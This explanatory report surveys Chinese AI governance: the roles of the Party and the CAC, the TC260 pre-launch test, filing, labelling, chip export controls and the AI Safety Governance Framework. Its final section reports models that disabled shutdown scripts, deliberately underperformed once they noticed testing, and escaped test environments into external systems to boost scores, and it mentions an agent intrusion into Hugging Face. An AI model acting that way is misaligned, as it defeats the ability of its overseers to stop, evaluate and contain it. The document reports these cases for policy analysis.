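# AI governance in China: domestic rules, safety institutions and diplomacy

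## What does China want from AI, and who decides?

China governs AI through Communist Party directives, laws, ministry rules, technical standards and institutions that promote the technology and restrict its use. It has no comprehensive AI law. Most of the binding requirements come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, and chatbots. Chinese leaders want AI to be used throughout the economy by the 2030s and to run on Chinese technology. They also want the Party to keep control of AI systems and the content they produce.

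The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). A Chinese policy on "AI *anquan*" may concern fraud, censorship, hacking or a system that people can no longer stop, and readers can often tell which only from the context.

### Who makes the policy

The Party sets the direction of AI policy. Xi Jinping, its general secretary, and the Politburo, its top two dozen officials, set priorities in speeches and study sessions, and ministries then repeat the wording in their own documents. Xi also chairs the Party's commission for cyberspace, and the CAC is that commission's office under a second name. The CAC is therefore both a Party body responsible for online ideology and a state agency that can write binding rules and fine companies. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), "human control" of AI effectively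 means control by such Party bodies.

On the government side, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues national policies to every province and ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, oversees computing infrastructure and data policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturers and telecom networks, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the Ministry of Commerce licenses exports. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, supplies much of the practical detail by turning the general duties set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) into tests that a model can pass or fail.

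These responsibilities overlap. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) regard the overlap as typical of Chinese government. They note that in semiconductors and quantum technology, too, the leadership relies on several institutions that mix research, industrial policy and standards work, rather than on one independent agency.

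### What binds a company

Chinese law ranks its instruments, and AI policy uses all of them.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Overrides everything below it and can create any administrative penalty | Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 to mention AI |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds nationwide but may not contradict a law | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 |
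| Departmental rule | A ministry or the CAC, often several together | Binds companies, but can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Compulsory technical requirements | Labelling of AI-generated content, 2025 |
| Recommended national standard | State standards authorities, on drafts from committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a law, rule or contract refers to it | Security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |

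The CAC works mainly through departmental rules, which it can write and revise quickly without the legislature. These rules can impose nothing heavier than a modest fine on their own, so drafters who want stronger penalties have to cite an existing law, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Judges must apply laws and administrative regulations, but they only "refer to" departmental rules and may set one aside if it conflicts with higher law. Although recommended standards look even weaker, companies have little freedom to ignore them in practice, because officials rely on TC260's tests when they decide whether a chatbot may open to the public.

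Plans and policy "opinions" fall outside this ranking, and a company cannot violate a five-year plan. But officials' budgets and careers depend on these documents, and ministries and provinces write their own programmes to match.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

The State Council published the founding document, the New Generation AI Development Plan, in July 2017. Its goal for 2020 was for China to keep pace with the leading countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, lead the world in some technologies and applications, and have a first set of AI laws and safety assessments, with the core industry above 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion.

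The plan treated AI largely as a science to master. Policy since 2025 has put more weight on getting people to use it. In August 2025, China's State Council (2025), in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It set targets for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones, home appliances and wearables, so a country could go a long way towards 90% through the ordinary replacement of phones. The State Council also promised support for open-source AI, including course credit for students who contribute to it, and better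 procedures for security assessment and filing, the process by which companies submit algorithms and models to the CAC.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and appeared in March 2026, made this approach the framework for industrial policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. (Another count finds 30, presumably by a narrower rule.) Triolo, in the same forum, calls AI the plan's "organizing logic". The plan links models, chips, cloud services and applications in one programme and puts heavy stress on self-reliance. It also briefly calls for exploring paths towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, but this hardly amounts to a race for AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories tend to define the term as "smart enough to do human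 work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

The new plan covers safety in much more detail than its predecessor, which had a single short reference to it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) identifies commitments to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, improve laws and ethics guidelines, and manage risk throughout a system's life through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The plan's wording closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. However, the only dangers the drafters name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The plan gives more sustained attention to employment than to any catastrophe, with provisions for retraining, job retention and labour-market monitoring.

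Two ministers' comments at that spring's legislative session illustrate the balance. The NDRC's Zheng Shanjie repeated the 2017 projection that AI-related output will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that AI must remain under people's control. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, also in the DigiChina forum, thinks the method behind this balance is what the plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology spread and step in quickly once a concrete harm appears. This approach has suited AI companies so far, but Zhang warns that its sudden swings can frighten investors, as the crackdown on internet platforms did after 2020.

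### The companies

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found little or no direct state support behind the success of DeepSeek, the start-up that changed foreign opinion of Chinese AI. The Hangzhou company grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. R1 came close to the best American systems, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it with far less computing power. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Political attention came after DeepSeek's success. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, and at least 72 local government agencies had installed its models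 by March 2025. Some executives reportedly could no longer travel freely.

By late 2026 DeepSeek had become partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, who think it has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests on the expectation that the state will back it. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a Chinese trade-press article that relies on foreign reports, reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan so far, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, the full V4-Pro in August and a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, in September, according to its release log.

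Several rivals now match it or do better. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which have been downloaded nearly one billion times, according to a count cited by Chatham House. Apple has agreed to build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, its devices' AI features, as Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026) reported on 1 November. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, has state investors and went public around the start of 2026. It has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the popular chatbot Doubao and is among the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips. Baidu, the search company, long argued for keeping models closed but released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

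The strongest Chinese model of 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened, and posted the weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July. In August, Chatham House also placed it third on the Vals Index, a composite of benchmarks, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models.

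### Why the laboratories give their models away

K3, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Most leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service or a partner's.

Chinese companies release open models mostly for commercial reasons. A free model attracts users to whom the company can later sell paid products, such as Alibaba's cloud services. Researchers also gain standing abroad when others build on their work, and once DeepSeek and Alibaba had adopted very permissive licences, competitors found it hard not to follow. Graylin and colleagues add that text services earn little inside China, so growth depends on foreign customers, who have less reason to trust or pay for a closed Chinese product. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government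 had not pressed them to open or close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep certain models closed as a business matter.

Official support has still helped, mainly through education, research funding, computing infrastructure and public praise, and only to a small extent through direct subsidy for open models. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in 2025 that this support could be withdrawn, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that would cover frontier models.

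### How far behind?

Estimates of how far China trails the American frontier depend heavily on who is measuring and what they measure. The smallest figures are percentage gaps on benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

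US government testers find a larger lag. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the Chinese model, from June 2026, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a six-month lag. In hacking skill, it matched an American model only four months older. Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, but in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

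Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimates that China is six to eight months behind the United States and says it is not falling further back. He interprets the joint British and American test as showing a lag of about six months in hacking. The testers published scores but did not convert them into months.

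A small gap in benchmark scores can be consistent with a lag of several months. Strong models score close together near the top of an established benchmark, where a difference of a few points may represent half a year of work, and their results differ more on long, difficult tasks. Developers' own results deserve the most caution because companies choose which tests to publish. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's September announcement that V4.1-Flash beat K3 on several tests and some American models on others. On the evidence from mid-2026, the safest estimate is that Chinese models lag American ones by roughly half a year, and by less for some uses.

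How Moonshot got this close is also in dispute. The White House accuses it of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions. K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which McGuire takes as a sign that the accusation is true. But distillation can replace only part of the training process. The rest takes computing power, which is where American policy has the most effect.

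### The chip constraint

Training a large model requires thousands of specialised processors working together. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling China the most powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, an even less powerful Nvidia chip, but reversed the decision that summer.

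Trump made a larger reversal after meeting Xi in late 2025, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip though not from Nvidia's newest generation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 Washington considered applications one by one, charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

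By then the Chinese government had become reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the CAC had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and that September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials were similarly reluctant about the H200, and cleared the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive,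 Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped, but gave no reason.

China's other response has been to restrict mineral exports. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machinery. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, the Ministry of Commerce began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it extended the system to foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths and announced case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. It suspended the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce. Their effect on chip supply was therefore never properly tested, but they gave Beijing a means of pressure it had lacked in 2022.

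China's long-term answer is to make its own chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer in Shanghai, makes them without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which China cannot buy. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's processors are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that a usable Chinese version of the machines is perhaps five years away. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, joins up to 8,192 Ascend chips into a system that works like one computer. This helps more with training models than with running them cheaply for customers.

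Huawei's capacity to make chips is uncertain because the company does not publish it, and the best-known outside figures are more than a year old. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would put 2025 output at roughly 300,000, well above Kessler's maximum. SMIC, which manufactures chips for Huawei, has probably added capacity since then.

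Meanwhile, the government is trying to get more from the hardware it has. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to the DigiChina forum, notes that the Five-Year Plan includes a national network for sending computing work to idle data centres and pushes organisations to move onto large public clouds. One state-backed estimate puts China's cloud utilisation at 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States.

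### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese engineers' own complaints. Two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026 heard from nearly every researcher that they had too little advanced computing power. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) cites this as evidence that the controls are "imperfect, but they're biting". Engineers also lose time adapting their models to Huawei's chips. According to McGuire, K3 is also a sign of continued dependence, because the White House says that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. If the best Chinese model did need Nvidia hardware, then Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

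Critics think the same case shows that the controls have failed. Chinese companies rent foreign data centres, link weaker chips into larger systems and design models that need less computation, and these skills will outlast any particular American rule. Chips also get through by smuggling and resale. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records of such a purchase as recently as October. Graylin and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that the controls do hold back Chinese work at the frontier, but that each further tightening has less effect because Chinese industry has organised itself around them.

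The evidence favours a limited version of the supporters' case. The controls have slowed Chinese laboratories and raised their costs, though nobody can observe how far ahead those laboratories would be without them. They have not stopped a Chinese company from coming within about half a year of the frontier. Much now depends on rented computing, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict with a rule in mid-November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the chip controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia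 and three other countries need additional licences.

Beijing's own import policy makes the effect of any such rule harder to judge. The chips waiting in Hong Kong had American approval, but the Chinese government held them back to protect demand for domestic ones. Part of the shortage that Chinese researchers now complain of is therefore one their own leaders have chosen to accept for the sake of self-reliance.

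## What must a company do to offer an AI service in China?

Suppose a Hangzhou start-up called Lantern has trained a language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The chatbot will answer questions, draw pictures, read its answers aloud and suggest articles. Lantern needed no permit to train the model, but before launch it must test the model for prohibited content, send the results to the internet regulator and obtain a filing number. Once the service is running, Lantern must label what the model produces and act on illegal content.

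### The data laws

Lantern's duties begin when it collects training data. Like any internet company, it must follow three general laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires it to secure its systems, verify users' identities and stop illegal content from spreading. The Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by how much a leak would harm the country and sets the strictest duties for "important" and "core" data. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, requires Lantern to have a legal basis, usually consent, for using personal information, and to get separate consent for sensitive kinds such as health records. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

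The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethics norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It places no direct duty on Lantern. The same amendment also raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan, which matters more to the company.

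### Three sets of rules for one chatbot

Lantern's chatbot falls under several of the CAC's rules. Because it suggests articles, it is subject to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in December 2021. These also cover news feeds, search rankings and the systems that assign work to delivery riders. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) list the main duties in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and a company may not use their habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. It must also offer a mode for minors that limits content and time. Fines under these rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

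The pictures and the synthetic voice fall under the deep synthesis rules, which were issued in 2022 and took effect in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the legal term for using algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The rules apply both to companies that supply the technology and to those that offer it to users. If Lantern lets users edit a person's face or voice, it has to remind them to get that person's consent.

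The third set covers the chatbot as a whole. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any service that generates content for the public in mainland China. They also cover foreign services available there, which the CAC can have blocked. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so Lantern could use the model internally without filing it.

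Under the measures, Lantern must use lawful data sources, respect intellectual property, prevent discrimination and keep users' inputs confidential. Its content must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of national and civic virtues, and may not incite subversion or separatism or harm the nation's image. Lantern is responsible for the chatbot's answers as their "producer", even though users write the prompts. If Lantern finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

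The CAC's first draft, published in April 2023, was much harsher than the final text of that July. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the two. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is practically impossible with text from the internet. The final version requires them to "employ effective measures" to improve the data. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for preventing a model from producing the same illegal content again, a ban on profiling users from what they type, and the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Sun and Zeng attribute several of these changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from state research institutes. Even without the draft's fines, regulators can still apply the penalties in the three data laws and suspend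 a service.

### The test before launch

The measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to pass one. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, provided that guidance in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, though its introduction links it to filing.

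Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

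Lantern has to check a sample before collecting data from a website or other source, and again after collection. It cannot use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". The main tests then work as follows, with the same sizes and pass marks in 2024 and 2025.

| What the test covers | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
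| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the risks |
| Prompts the model must refuse | At least 500 | 300 prompts | At least 95% refused |
| Prompts the model must answer | At least 500 | 300 prompts | No more than 5% refused |

Under the last two tests, Lantern's model should refuse to write a leaflet calling for a province's independence but should answer a question about how the National People's Congress works. The must-answer bank has to include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health. Because 16 refusals in a sample of 300 are enough to fail, the model has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept rather than refuse every political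 question.

The 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to what the model produces before any filter acts on it. Lantern also has to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and screen what users type. These filters are meant to catch much of the bad content the model produces.

The 2025 standard is broader than the 2024 document. It applies the data checks separately to text, images, audio and video, requires question banks in every language the service supports, and adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). It also lets providers decide how many bad prompts should get a user suspended, which the 2024 document set at three in a row or five in a day. However, it leaves out the 2024 document's instruction to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons.

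Companies may run the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm. They write their own question banks, so Lantern has an obvious reason to choose easy questions. The editors of the English translation of the 2025 standard also doubt that officials can enforce its stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

### Getting a filing number

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Lantern submits its assessment report, user agreement, keyword list and test questions to the CAC's provincial office in Zhejiang. Officials there review the documents and test the model with their own questions, so submitting easy test questions is of limited help. They then forward the application to the CAC in Beijing for the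 final decision.

A chatbot filing works much like a licence, because Lantern cannot open to the public until it has a filing number, although a filing in Chinese administrative law is normally just a notification. Lantern must also enter its recommendation and synthesis algorithms in a separate public registry, which the CAC set up under the 2021 rules.

A company that builds on someone else's model faces a simpler process. If Lantern had connected its app to a model that another company had already filed, it would only need to register the app with the local office. Either way, Lantern has to display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

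The number of approved services has grown quickly. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, according to Sun and Zeng. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) reports 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 a year later. The latest official count, from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by 31 October 2026. The CAC accepted 133 of the filings in September and October. It does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up, so the totals show that the system can process many services but don't measure how strict it is.

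### Labels people see and labels machines read

Since 1 September 2025, Lantern has also had to follow the CAC's labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. They require two kinds of label. When the chatbot generates a picture, the words "AI-generated" must appear on it in characters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, the characters must be at least 50 pixels tall.

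The other label is in the file's metadata, which software can read but viewers do not normally see. Lantern's picture would carry a field called "AIGC" with the value 1, meaning the content is AI-generated, along with a code for Lantern and a serial number for the picture. When someone posts the file on a social network, the network must check for this field and warn viewers. If the field is missing but the network detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content.

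Lantern may give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one and accept responsibility for labelling it, and if Lantern keeps a record for at least six months. A screenshot also removes the metadata. The labelling system should therefore work better against careless sharing than determined fraud.

### If the chatbot becomes a companion

Lantern now adds a character that remembers users' troubles and talks to them every evening. This brings it under newer rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The CAC published a draft of these rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and the rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education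 and ordinary question-answering, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), so Lantern's original chatbot would probably stay outside them.

Lantern may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other companion service. The company must not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into harmful decisions. If a user shows signs of addiction, Lantern must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears suicidal, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December draft would also have required a human operator to take over some of these conversations, and would have required consent before a company trained on any user's chats. The final rules require separate consent only for sensitive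 personal information.

Lantern must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has submitted the assessment. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health, so an order to suspend the service would hurt a large company far more. One of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 was a companion service.

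The companion may also need an ethics review. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that ten departments published on 2 April 2026, with immediate effect. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, and certain projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. The industry ministry is still organising cities to carry out the measures, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), so it is too early to know how demanding the reviews will be.

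### Campaigns, local rules and courts

After launch, Lantern is most likely to deal with the regulator during an enforcement campaign. The CAC's 2026 campaign against "AI application chaos" began in April, and its first phase concentrated on unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and removed over 6 million items and nine open-source datasets. A similar phase in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 products. In Zhejiang, where Lantern is based, officials made companies improve their models' filters and retest them frequently.

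The second phase concerned what people do with AI. By early September it had led to the removal of another 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, sexual content from chatbot characters, and accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels in ways officials considered vulgar. All these figures come from the CAC, which does not break them down by offence.

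City and provincial rules mostly promote the industry. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted AI regulations in 2022. Shenzhen's regulation allows trials of low-risk products that meet international standards when China has no standards of its own, and Shanghai's provides for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish. The city of Beijing has more detailed rules for self-driving cars, which took effect in April 2025.

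Courts have ruled on questions that the CAC's rules leave open. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable after its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan, partly because the site had no complaints channel, risk warning or labels. If Lantern neglects an administrative duty, it could therefore also lose a private lawsuit. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a voice actress's rights extended to an AI copy of her voice that listeners could recognise, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. The same court ruled in November 2023 that a man owned the copyright in a picture he made with an image generator, because his choice of prompts and settings showed intellectual effort. These rulings do not bind other Chinese courts.

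### Why there is no AI law yet

A single AI law could replace many of these separate rules. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later programmes were vaguer. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that Chinese legal scholars did not agree that the country needed a comprehensive law yet. The present system also suits the government in some ways, because a law would take longer to make than a CAC rule, would force ministries to settle who is in charge, and could impose costs on companies that Beijing wants to catch up with American ones.

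Two groups of scholars have written model AI laws. The draft from a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a national AI authority and require permits only for uses on a "negative list", with lighter duties for everything else. The draft by Zhang Linghan and colleagues would place special duties on "critical" AI, such as systems used in important infrastructure. Zhou has since argued that the State Council also needs legal power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

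Official language on AI legislation became firmer in 2026. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms. Its agenda schedules draft laws on cybercrime and road traffic for submission to the legislature, but not one on AI. On 3 November the NDRC, the planning ministry, repeated the promise of faster legislation and also promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that officials also plan to monitor job losses and revise outdated rules. They have not published a text or a timetable.

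### Censorship or safety?

Critics argue that this system mainly enforces political censorship, and the pre-launch test is good evidence for their view. The filter library must contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each form of discrimination, but there is no minimum for the other 14 risks. None of the 31 risks mentions cyberattacks or weapons by name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has observed that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic law, policy and values than foreign tests, which put more weight on frontier risks.

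Defenders reply that the same rules protect people from fraud, discrimination and misuse of their data, and that enforcing them has given China a capacity to oversee AI that many governments lack. Provincial officials now test models before release, companies maintain question banks and monitoring staff, and app stores check filing numbers. CAICT has also tested for other dangers. It examined 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and found that people without expertise could obtain working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China.

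The critics are right about what the compulsory test measures today, and the defenders are right that officials could fairly easily add questions about malware, but those questions would cover only part of the problem. A list of prompts can show whether a model will write a forbidden sentence, but finding out whether it can break into a company's network takes specialists, computing power and many attempts. The filing requirement also applies only when a company offers a model to the public. If Lantern built a far more dangerous model and kept it for its own engineers, the generative AI measures would not require it to tell anyone.

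## How does China deal with catastrophic risk and loss of control?

Chinese officials deal with the risks that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon, or might resist its operators, mainly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies have no legal duty to follow. TC260's pre-launch test does not check for either risk. TC260 has published the framework three times under the CAC's guidance, in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect Chinese committees to turn theirs into binding standards much faster.

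### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as false answers, poisoned training data or a model that deceives its testers. Application risks come from use and misuse, such as an agent with too much access to a company's files, a robot that injures a worker or an automated cyberattack. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, culture and the environment. They include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the inherent risks because they can cut off the supply of chips and software, another example of *anquan* meaning both safety and security.

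| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds self-improving AI, and cites models that have already resisted shutdown |
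| Other main additions | | Open-weight models, jobs, a way to grade risks | A separate risk management framework for agents |

The largest change in 3.0 is that TC260 now says some of this behaviour has happened. It cites models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did badly once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. It names no companies, but the last description fits the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 also writes that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will move beyond their control.

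Version 3.0 distinguishes four sources of risk in agents: stolen or excessive permissions, faulty plans, compromised tools and corrupted memory. TC260 also warns that an agent may decide on its own to attack another system to complete a legitimate task.

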